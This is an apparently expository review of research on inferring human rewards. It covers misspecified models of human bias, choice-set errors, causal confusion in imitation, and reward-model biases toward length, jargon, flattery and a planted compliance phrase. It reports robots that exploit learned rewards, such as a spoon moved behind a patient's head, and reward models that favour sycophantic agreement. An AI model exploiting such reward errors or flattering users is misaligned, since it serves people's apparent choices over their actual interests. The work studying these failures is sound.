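The simulations used 20 random problems, each with 10 situations and two actions per situation. Three situations could carry a reward, and each reward could take one of four values, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate reward functions. The system was given 3, 15 or 30 of the person's actions and used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each candidate, so any errors came from the person's bias or the system's model of it, not from approximation.

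The measure was log loss, the negative natural log of the probability that the system assigns to the true reward, so lower scores are better. A system that assigns the true reward 50% scores 0.69. A system that makes no inference and treats all 64 candidates as equally likely scores 4.16. A system that becomes confident in the wrong candidate and assigns the true one only 0.1% scores 6.9.

When the simulated person had a systematic bias but the system assumed noisy rationality, the system could score worse than if it had made no inference. Making this mistake mattered far more than which bias the person had. The result depends partly on the use of log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. The result also shows only that the system's beliefs got worse, not how much harm it would do by acting on them.

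In many cases, a system that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong degree did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even mistaking one version of short-sightedness for the other did less damage than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person could reveal more than a rational one if the system modelled the bias correctly. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had this effect at one or more strengths. They compared the most informative strength of each bias with full rationality, so the result does not show that people with a typical amount of bias are more informative.

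The simplest case has two options, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational person always takes the second, so their choices don't show which of the three values it has. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on its value. With enough choices, a system that knows β can infer the value.

### A short-sighted person on the ice

Chan and colleagues give two examples of short-sightedness on a frozen lake of 25 squares. The person can move in four directions but slips sideways 20% of the time. The penalty for falling into a hole is 10, and there are two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4.

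In the first example, the person walks to the reward at the bottom of the lake, although another is further away at the top. A noisily rational person would do this only if the bottom reward were worth nearly as much as the top one, so a system that assumes noisy rationality infers that it is. But this person plans at most four steps ahead, and the top reward is too far away to affect their plan. They would have taken the same path even if the top reward had been worth four times as much as the bottom one. A system that accounted for the four-step limit would infer that the person wants the bottom reward, but would infer nothing about the top one.

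In the second example, the large reward is worth 4 and the small one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person walks around the hole to the large reward in both cases, so we cannot tell from the path whether they want the small reward. Someone who plans five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. A system given this five-step limit can therefore infer from their path whether they want the small reward.

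A driving simulation gave the same result. A driver wanted to move into a lane with two slower cars, and the system had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between the cars, so the system learned almost nothing, and its log loss of 1.38 was about the same as guessing among the four. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69. Chan and colleagues suggested training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but had not tested this on real people. In all these cases, the system could benefit from the bias only because it knew how far ahead the person planned.

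### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

No model of a real person is exact, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the correct probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the correct ones.

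One discouraging theorem covers problems in which actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model of human behaviour, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person whom the model describes within that limit but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

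In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the person's reward parameter θ determines which actions they like. If θ is near 0 they like low numbers, and if it is near 1 they like high ones. The system sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is about 1. The person's θ is actually about 0, but they have a bias that makes actions extremely close to 1 a billion times more likely. If the bias affects only a range a trillionth wide, the person chooses an action in that range less than one time in a thousand. The system's assumed model of their behaviour is therefore almost exactly right overall, and its inference is wrong only because the one action it saw fell in that range.

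The proof takes the recorded actions as given, then constructs a person who is biased in exactly those actions. Real people's biases do not depend on which actions a system records, so Hong and colleagues consider this kind of failure unlikely in practice.

The encouraging theorem adds an assumption called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the graph must be a dome that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then, on average over possible datasets,

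squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

The divergence here is averaged over the situations that the person actually reaches under their true reward. The system picks the reward that fits the data best, which is at the top of the dome formed by plotting fit against reward. The true reward fits less well only because the model is wrong, so it can be below the top by no more than the model's error. On a steeply curved dome, a point slightly below the top must also be close to it horizontally, so the inferred reward is close to the true one.

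The bound on the squared error is proportional to the model's divergence, so halving the guaranteed error in the reward itself requires a quarter of the divergence. The bound also depends heavily on c. For noisy choices between two options whose values differ by x, the curvature is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is 0.25 when the options are equally good but only about 0.0025 when they differ by 6. If differences can be that large, 2/c is about 800, and the theorem guarantees very little unless the model is extremely accurate.

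Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity by saying that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. They found that even a grid of nine squares can violate this condition. In their example, going up was the best move when the reward parameter was between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assumed that the data are enough to identify the reward, which sets aside the ambiguities caused by reward shaping.

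For errors in the discount factor, Hong and colleagues proved that the model's error grows at most in proportion to the error in the factor. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin the inference, because Skalse and Abate allowed enormous rewards that cancel out, while Hong and colleagues limited the size of rewards. Even with that limit, their bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, and a discount factor of 0.98 mistaken for 0.99, it allows a KL divergence of 400, which is too large to rule anything out.

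### Small errors in practice

Because the theorems leave much open, Hong and colleagues also ran simulations. In three small grids, a person could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and falling into lava ended the walk with no reward. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and set out for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The system assumed that the person had neither bias and tried to infer the value of the goal. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward, which grew less than proportionally with the model error.

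The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The system had to infer where the pad was from how the player flew. The simulated players either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 real people and trained a policy to imitate them. These players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A system that assumes expert flying could easily mistake the crash site for the target. The researchers mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal one and raised the imitation policy's share in stages to make the system's model of the players more accurate. As that share rose, the error in the inferred location fell, and there was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the reward.

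This experiment is unusual because it combines real human mistakes with a known goal. The game set the players' goal, so the researchers could check the answer. But they improved the model by adding the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A psychologist's theory of how people fly might be wrong in a different way, and improving it might not reduce the error so smoothly. The system also had to infer only one number.

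These results are compatible with the more worrying ones from Chan and colleagues, who tested what happens when a system leaves out a bias entirely, which can be a large error. Hong and colleagues started with an accurate model and gradually made it worse. They also measured the distance between rewards, which does not penalise confidence the way log loss does.

### Options the person never had

A system can have the right model of how someone chooses but be wrong about what they were choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they did not notice a cheaper, larger, dull one. A system that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

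The researchers tested this kind of error in four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. Each simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, while the system assumed a different set. The table gives the average regret, which is how much less reward the system earned than one that knew the real options. A negative number means the system earned more reward with the wrong assumption.

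| Did the person have the best option? | The system's mistake | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options the person did not have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Did both | −0.001 |
| No | Added options the person did not have | 0.23 |
| No | Did both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference to what the system did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad trials. There were 24 trials of each kind, and one, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half the total in that row.

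In the worst cases, the system inferred the opposite of the true motive. Suppose a person can take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The system omits the worse route from the person's options and wrongly includes several shorter, safer ones. The chosen route is then the longest option and has the most lava, so the system infers that the person wants to walk a long way through lava.

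The researchers also proved that some mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the person would pick the same option from either set, and the system is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. The loss from one mistake then equals the gain from the reverse mistake, so the expected regret is zero. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, because people often overlook options, and a system that ignores this will consistently assume that they were choosing from more options than they were.

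The paper suggests that a system should err towards assuming a large set of options, because a large set is more likely to include options worse than the one chosen. This would help in the lava example but not with the peanuts, where the system's list was already too long and the shopper bought the worst packet on it. There, the system would need to know which packets the shopper noticed.

### Assuming more noise, and collecting more data

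Most systems also have to assume how reliably a person picks the better option. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when this assumption is wrong. They simulated people with four levels of the rationality constant β, ranging from random to nearly perfect choices, and had the system assume each of the four values in turn. When data were scarce, the system did best if it assumed the person was less rational than they were. Overall, slightly underestimating rationality seemed safer than overestimating it.

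A likely reason is that a lower β makes the system treat each choice as weaker evidence. Suppose the system has to decide whether A is better than B by 1 or B is better than A by 1, and it sees the person choose A once. With β = 3, that choice makes the first possibility 20 times as likely as the second. With β = 1, the first is only 2.7 times as likely, so the system can recover more easily if the choice was a slip. Bajgar and colleagues measured how much probability the system gave to the best action, not how accurately it inferred the reward, and they varied only the amount of random noise. A system that assumed more noise would be less confident about the short-sighted person on the ice, but it would still lean towards the wrong conclusion.

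More data will not necessarily correct it either, because every further walk to the bottom reward supports the same mistake. Extra data can fail even when the person has no systematic bias. Villin and colleagues proved that the error a system makes in a new environment has two parts. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that do not affect behaviour in the environments where the person gave the demonstrations, so no number of demonstrations there will remove it.

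In their simulations, the reward learned from 100 demonstrations in one environment led to a worst-case loss of 0.18 across 1,000 new environments. When the 100 demonstrations were spread over ten very different environments, the loss was about 0.03. Spreading them gave no advantage when the ten environments all revealed the same information. In a test with mazes, the most useful mazes often had no route to any goal. The simulated person then wandered at random, so the system could infer that the squares within reach were all equally rewarding.

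### People who are still learning what they like

The simulated people described so far know what they want, even if they pursue it badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead consider a user of a film service who tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The early choices are partly experiments, so a system that treats them all as signs of a settled taste will misread them.

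One of the two models is a no-regret learner, whose average loss from not picking the best option shrinks towards zero over time. A system can do almost as well as this learner just by assuming that the learner likes best whatever it chose last. But the system cannot always learn how much the learner likes anything else. If someone watches only thrillers, the system cannot tell whether they enjoy every genre equally or get nothing from the others.

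The other learner, who gradually becomes noisily rational, still chooses other genres now and then. The system can count how often they choose each genre and convert the frequencies into rewards. Its error comes partly from the limited number of choices and partly from the time the person takes to learn their own tastes. If the person learns quickly enough and keeps trying every genre, both errors shrink as the record grows. The proof assumes that the system knows the person's rationality constant.

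### How common each bias is

Simulations can show how badly a system does when a person has a particular bias, but finding out how many people have that bias requires real data. Suppose a simulation shows that a system infers the wrong reward for 80% of short-sighted people and 5% of everyone else. If 10% of its users are short-sighted, it will infer the wrong reward for 12.5% of all users. If 60% are short-sighted, that figure rises to 50%.

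The researchers chose which biases to simulate and how strong to make them. The choice-set experiments mostly drew people's options at random, which the researchers call unrealistic. The true reward was always among the candidates the system considered, but a real system's candidates may not include the right motive, such as Erna's good manners.

Researchers can estimate some biases from real behaviour, for example by working out how many steps ahead people seem to plan. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's biases from their desires, so these estimates also depend on assumptions about what people want.

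## Controlled experiments on reward models: planted clues and single-attribute edits

A reward model can give most of the credit to the wrong feature after a single comparison. The simplest case is a linear reward model, which multiplies each measured attribute of an answer by a weight and adds up the results. Training changes the weights to make people's recorded choices more probable. Under the standard choice formula, one comparison changes each weight by

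step size × (1 − P) × (attribute of the chosen answer − attribute of the rejected answer)

where P is the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice before the update. Choices that the model already expected therefore change the weights very little.

Suppose a rater picks the more accurate of two answers. It scores 1 point higher on accuracy and is 400 words longer, which counts as 4 because length is measured in hundreds of words. The model starts with both weights at zero, so P is 0.5, and the step size is 1. The weight on accuracy rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the weight on length by 0.5 × 4 = 2. Although the rater did not care about length, it gets four times the credit because the answers differed more in length than in accuracy. People do something similar when they assume that someone chose an option for its most extreme feature.

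The model now gives this choice a probability of 99.98%, so more comparisons of the same kind would barely change it. But if a rival answer is one unit less accurate and one unit longer, the model predicts only an 18% chance that people will pick the more accurate answer.

Now suppose the first update also includes a comparison in which the more accurate answer is the shorter one.

| Chosen answer | Change in accuracy weight | Change in length weight |
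|---|---|---|
| More accurate by 1, longer by 4 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| More accurate by 1, shorter by 4 | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| Both together | +1.0 | 0 |

Accuracy gets all the credit. Thousands of comparisons like the first would not produce this result, because only data that separate length from accuracy can show which one mattered. Such data also have to be common enough. If nine of every ten chosen answers are longer by 4 and the tenth is shorter by 4, length still gets 3.2 times as much credit as accuracy in the first update. Further training would correct this in such a simple model, but larger models trained on real data are less predictable, so researchers test them with planted clues and edited answers.

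### A clue planted for an imitator

Imitation learning need not represent a motive, but an imitator can still connect an action with the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving system whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, whereas without a view of the dashboard it would have had to learn from cues such as a pedestrian in the road. Braking when the light is on works well on recordings of human drivers, but on the road the light stays off until somebody brakes, so the system fails to stop for a pedestrian.

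To test this, de Haan and colleagues showed imitators the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen in Atari games. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous action helps predict the next. In Pong, imitators that saw the number predicted new expert moves better than those that did not, but they played worse. Across the tasks, imitators with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or never did.

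An earlier driving simulation by Wang and colleagues showed the same pattern without a planted clue. When the imitator also received the car's past positions, it predicted the human driver better, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that worked. They either asked the expert what to do in the situations where the subsets disagreed most, or ran the network with different subsets and compared the scores. Both methods collect data that separates the candidate causes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method that needs only the original recordings, but its designers had to know in advance that the previous action was the misleading cue.

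### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) looked for the same problem in reward models, using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers produced robot movements of varying quality by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label the better of two movements. They then fitted a reward model to 52,326 of these comparisons and trained a robot to maximise it.

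| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing robot than for the successful one, so the robots did not fail because training had stopped short of the best behaviour. In the feeding task, the learned reward averaged 277 for the robot trained on it and 124 for the robot trained on the true reward.

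In the feeding task, for instance, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. If the spoon is 10 centimetres in front, moving it to the mouth increases the reward whether the distance is signed or absolute. But a spoon 5 centimetres behind the mouth has a signed distance of −5, so it gets a higher learned reward than a spoon in the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

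In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning produced speeds far higher than any in those data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds helped a lot in this task. It did not help in the feeding task, because the distance to the mouth was relevant but the model had learned the wrong relationship between distance and reward.

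Leaving out relevant inputs also caused failures. In one version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received information about the food and 4% when it did not. In the failures, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so the failures came from the reward model and not from the robot's inability to do the task.

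The scratching task remained almost impossible to learn even when Tien and colleagues provided more data, a larger model, perfect preferences and all the relevant measurements. Success rose sharply only when they added a ready-made input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch. A system watching Erna would similarly need an input that recorded whether a piece of fruit was the last one.

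Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of bad behaviour throughout. When the simulated raters made errors, reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% sometimes led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. The new comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training data, so they contained few examples of spoons behind heads and none of very fast spinning.

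*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure "reward confusion" and compares it with a video game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end. Agents trained on the game can learn to run right instead of collecting the coin. The experiments use small simulated worlds and computer-generated preferences, so they do not show how often the reward models behind commercial chatbots make the same mistake.

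### A planted phrase in chatbot data

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a clue in Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They call the phrase sycophantic, although it expresses willingness more than flattery.

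The planted phrase was a very strong clue. If the researchers added it to each answer independently, exactly one answer has the phrase in 68% of pairs, and people chose that answer in 94% of those pairs. Someone who always picked the answer with the phrase, and guessed at random when both or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time. A standard reward model trained and tested on the original data was right only 70.6% of the time. The false clue therefore predicted people's choices better than what this model had learned about their actual preferences.

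For the test, the researchers added the phrase to 30% of both the chosen and the rejected answers, so it no longer indicated which was better. The standard model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than without the planted phrase. A model that followed the phrase whenever only one answer had it, and otherwise judged as well as before, would be right about 62% of the time. The standard model did slightly worse than that, which suggests it relied on the phrase almost completely. On four other sets of comparisons, its average accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

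Yang and colleagues also tested their own reward model, CausalRM, which lost only 1.7 and 1.1 points. It divides its internal description of an answer into two parts and calculates the score from one. Training limits how much information the part used for scoring can hold, and removes from the other part anything that would help predict people's choices.

It is unclear why this works. The phrase predicted choices very well in the training data, so removing predictive information from the unused part should, if anything, push the phrase into the part that sets the score. The limit on information probably explains some of the benefit, because an older method that has such a limit but does not divide the description lost 4.0 points on the main test, much less than the standard model. The experiment covered only one fixed phrase, which is easier to isolate than a general habit of agreeing with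 users.

### Length as a natural clue

Better answers are often longer, so experimenters don't need to plant length as a clue in preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the influence of length in *A Long Way to Go*, using three datasets: answers to web questions judged by people, answers to technical questions ranked by upvotes, and conversations with automatically generated preferences.

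| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of reward gain that length did not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

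Reward models trained on comparisons that longer answers won slightly more often came to depend heavily on length. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. On the web questions, almost none of the gain remained. They then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. The resulting chatbot beat its untrained version about as often as one trained with the reward model did.

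The language models that judged those contests may favour long answers, but this probably does not explain the whole result. On the conversation data, picking the longest of eight answers from the model before it was rewarded for length gave even longer text but won only 52% of the time. Rewarding length during training must therefore have changed something besides the answers' length.

The reward models learned little from most comparisons. They made confident predictions on only a small share of them, and these predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On the web questions this removed the correlation with length, but it also reduced accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On the conversations the correlation stayed at 0.62. Balancing one attribute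 is therefore not always enough, even though it worked perfectly in the linear example.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Long answers may contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward does not show that length caused the higher score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore edited answers to change one attribute at a time and kept the rest as similar as possible. They tested length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness.

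The experiment used 100 questions for each attribute. A language model rewrote an answer to add the attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites helps control for other changes that rewriting can make, such as correcting grammar. Three people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was the standard for assessing four reward models trained on the same widely used preference dataset.

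On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, which both the reward models and the people strongly favoured, they disagreed only about 15% of the time.

The result for flattery is harder to interpret because the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on about 41% of pairs. Similar overall rates do not show that a reward model has learned when people welcome flattery, since two judges can each choose the flattering answer half the time but do so on different pairs. The mismatch was more obvious for commercial language models acting as judges, which chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

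The overall figure of 39.4% comes from pairs of answers that the researchers made similar in everything except one attribute, so it is not an error rate for ordinary use. People may have had only weak preferences between such answers, and a majority of three judges is a noisy standard. Ordinary pairs usually differ in more important ways, which makes them easier to rank.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also searched a sample of 2,500 training comparisons for the source of the errors. When only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models turned this small imbalance into a strong preference for jargon, even on the edited pairs, where people disliked it. Across all five attributes, the average correlation between an attribute and preference on the edited pairs was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

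The researchers then trained the reward models on extra comparisons in which a rejected answer had gained the unwanted attribute. The models' average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The extra data trained the models to give lower scores to lists and flattery in general, although people often liked them.

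*DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that rewrites the preferred answer to remove surface features such as formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. The test measures how much the answer's score lead over the rejected answer changes and whether it loses that lead. This can show which individual comparisons a reward model gets right only because of style.

### Newer reward models and the opposite error

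Developers have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested one older reward model and four newer ones, including the leader of a standard benchmark. For school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. A good reward model should prefer the concise and padded answers to the wrong one equally often.

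The older model was no better than chance at picking the correct answer when it was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove a preference for length.

Other biases remained. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed an admission of uncertainty. Adding such an admission to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also took questions that each reward model got right and had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models then scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one between 24% and 63% of the time.

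Some of these biases have a simple fix. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity over many padded answers and over many concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents padding. They then removed that component from the model's activity before it calculated the score. This reduced the length and uncertainty biases with little loss of general accuracy. It did not work for agreement with the user, because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong. A reward model should favour agreement when the user is correct, and removing a single direction cannot make it distinguish between the two cases.

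### When length is a real reason

People may want longer answers, so favouring length is not necessarily a bias. Singhal and colleagues pointed out that longer answers may be more informative, and the edited pairs show that people sometimes like lists even when the content stays the same. A reward model that favours lists in those cases has learned a real reason for people's choices.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in chatbot answers with what they reward. Of the features it measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey about people's values had not asked about it. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for the same increase in lists and headings. These estimates adjust for the question, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. The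 association with length was stronger for long questions and controversial topics, where people may well want more detail.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the clinical answers that won comparisons were systematically longer, even when they were no better on measures that matter for safety. A patient who picks the longer answer because it looks thorough presumably wants correct advice. A reward model that learns to favour length from such choices has identified what caused them, but not what the patient wanted.

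The French government's chatbot comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), faces a similar difficulty. Some users may judge answers by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both carefully. According to the paper, many such effects reflect ordinary tendencies of human judgement, not mistakes in recording choices, and are difficult to separate from genuine preferences.

Even experiments that change length directly may not show whether people prefer longer answers or better ones. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated answers of different quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. They then made new versions with the lengths reversed and asked the same people to judge again, collecting 300 judgements from 12 people. The paper concludes that this still does not separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance. This is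 probably because shortening a good answer usually removes some of what made it good.

Much of this trouble doesn't arise with mathematics problems, because the answer is right or wrong regardless of its length. For advice, explanations and essays, researchers would have to know why a particular reader wanted the longer answer, because someone revising for an exam may want every step and someone reading on a phone may want one sentence.

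### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If a developer decides that length is the wrong reason to reward an answer and penalises it, training will still push the chatbot to maximise the rest of its reward, which may contain other errors. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with one of the newer reward models and subtracted points for every hundred tokens (word fragments) in an answer. The answers became shorter but also more confident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed about the same as before training, so the penalty had caused both changes.

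A developer could easily miss this because audits usually test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the chatbot towards whatever answers score highest. If the fixed set contains few overconfident answers, a reward model that rewards confidence too much will lose very little accuracy on it. After training, the chatbot may produce overconfident answers all the time.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated only from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair to a reward model from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or makes the chatbot worse. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer in the set. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without causing another problem. They recommend using the repaired reward for selection or training,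 starting from at least two different chatbots, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

Another approach makes the weights visible. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a separate coefficient to each behaviour in a written list, like the linear model's weights for accuracy and length. A language model supplied the preferences, following Anthropic's published principles for its chatbot Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted coefficient for sycophancy was positive. The researchers could see the error and correct it by adding a penalty. They also tried ruling out negative coefficients for desirable behaviours and positive ones for undesirable behaviours. This method requires someone to list the behaviours and decide which are desirable.

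### Training pairs built around the right reasons

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method meant to avoid listing every possible false clue. Crome prompts a language model, called the oracle, to name the qualities that should matter for a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then creates two kinds of extra training data.

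To teach the reward model what should matter, the oracle rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities. It might insert a factual error and leave the rest unchanged, and training then treats the original as the better answer. In the linear example, the two answers differ by 1 in accuracy and 0 in length, so training increases only the weight on accuracy.

Rewriting can change other things by accident, such as when a clearer explanation also becomes longer. Crome therefore takes pairs of answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is any use for the new question, so a difference in length or style should not affect the score. For a tie, training minimises

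−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. This is smallest when d is zero. In the linear model, it changes each weight by the step size times (½ − P) times the difference in that attribute, where P is the probability that the model gives to the first answer.

After its first comparison, the linear model had a weight of 0.5 on accuracy and 2 on length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, they no longer differ in accuracy, because neither addresses it, but the first is still longer by 4. The model therefore scores the longer answer 8 higher and gives it a 99.97% probability of being preferred. Training on a tie changes the length weight by (0.5 − 0.9997) × 4, or almost −2, which brings it close to zero. The accuracy weight stays at 0.5. The length weight ends up so close to zero only because of the numbers chosen here, but the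 example shows how a tie can remove credit for length without anyone identifying length as a problem.

A neural network might learn only that length does not matter when both answers are irrelevant. The results suggest that the lesson carries over at least partly to ordinary questions. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on changes that should not affect an answer's value, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. Its best-performing version was more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of change than RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. Versions trained with ties also did better than one trained only on the improved and worsened answers.

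On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the gains varied by category. The table gives the accuracy of models that were all built on the same language model and compared two answers directly.

| | Standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
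| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome had a higher average score than RRM in all six combinations of language model and training method, but it did worse on ordinary chat in five of them and on difficult chat in three. Safety and reasoning questions have fairly clear standards of quality that an oracle can identify. In conversation, style may be part of what people want, so a method that treats it as irrelevant may lose useful information, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

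The theoretical argument for Crome is also more limited than its practical results. It assumes that attributes are either present or absent, and that each rewrite changes exactly one relevant attribute and leaves irrelevant ones unchanged. Real rewrites do not meet these conditions, as the example of the longer explanation shows.

Crome also does not reveal why the original raters made their choices. The oracle's judgement about what should count as a reason is a normative assumption, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be derived from behaviour alone. The method still worked with a weaker oracle, but the researchers measured accuracy on the same kinds of benchmark, not agreement with the raters' own reasons. Suppose students chose long explanations because they wanted every step. If the oracle listed only accuracy and relevance, Crome would train the reward model to ignore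 something the students cared about.

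## Audits of reward models that choose correctly for the wrong reason

Most of the reward models in the previous section output only a score, so researchers had to change answers one attribute at a time to find out what the score depended on. A generative reward model is a language model that compares two answers in writing before it names the better one. Researchers can read its reasons and compare them with the reasons people gave for the same choice. Two teams published audits of this kind in February 2026, and their results come closest to showing how often motive misattribution occurs.

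In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer sympathises and offers some advice in a bulleted list, and the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. A reward model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that bulleted lists are easy to scan. Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. A chatbot trained with such a reward model might learn to write lists rather than to be kind.

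### How often the reasons fail to match

To count these cases, Lai and colleagues needed a reference reason for every comparison, which they generated with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the HelpSteer3 dataset, several experts had compared each pair of chatbot answers and explained their choices, so Gemini merged their comments into one explanation. The other two datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, record only which answer was better, so the researchers gave Gemini that result and asked it to explain why.

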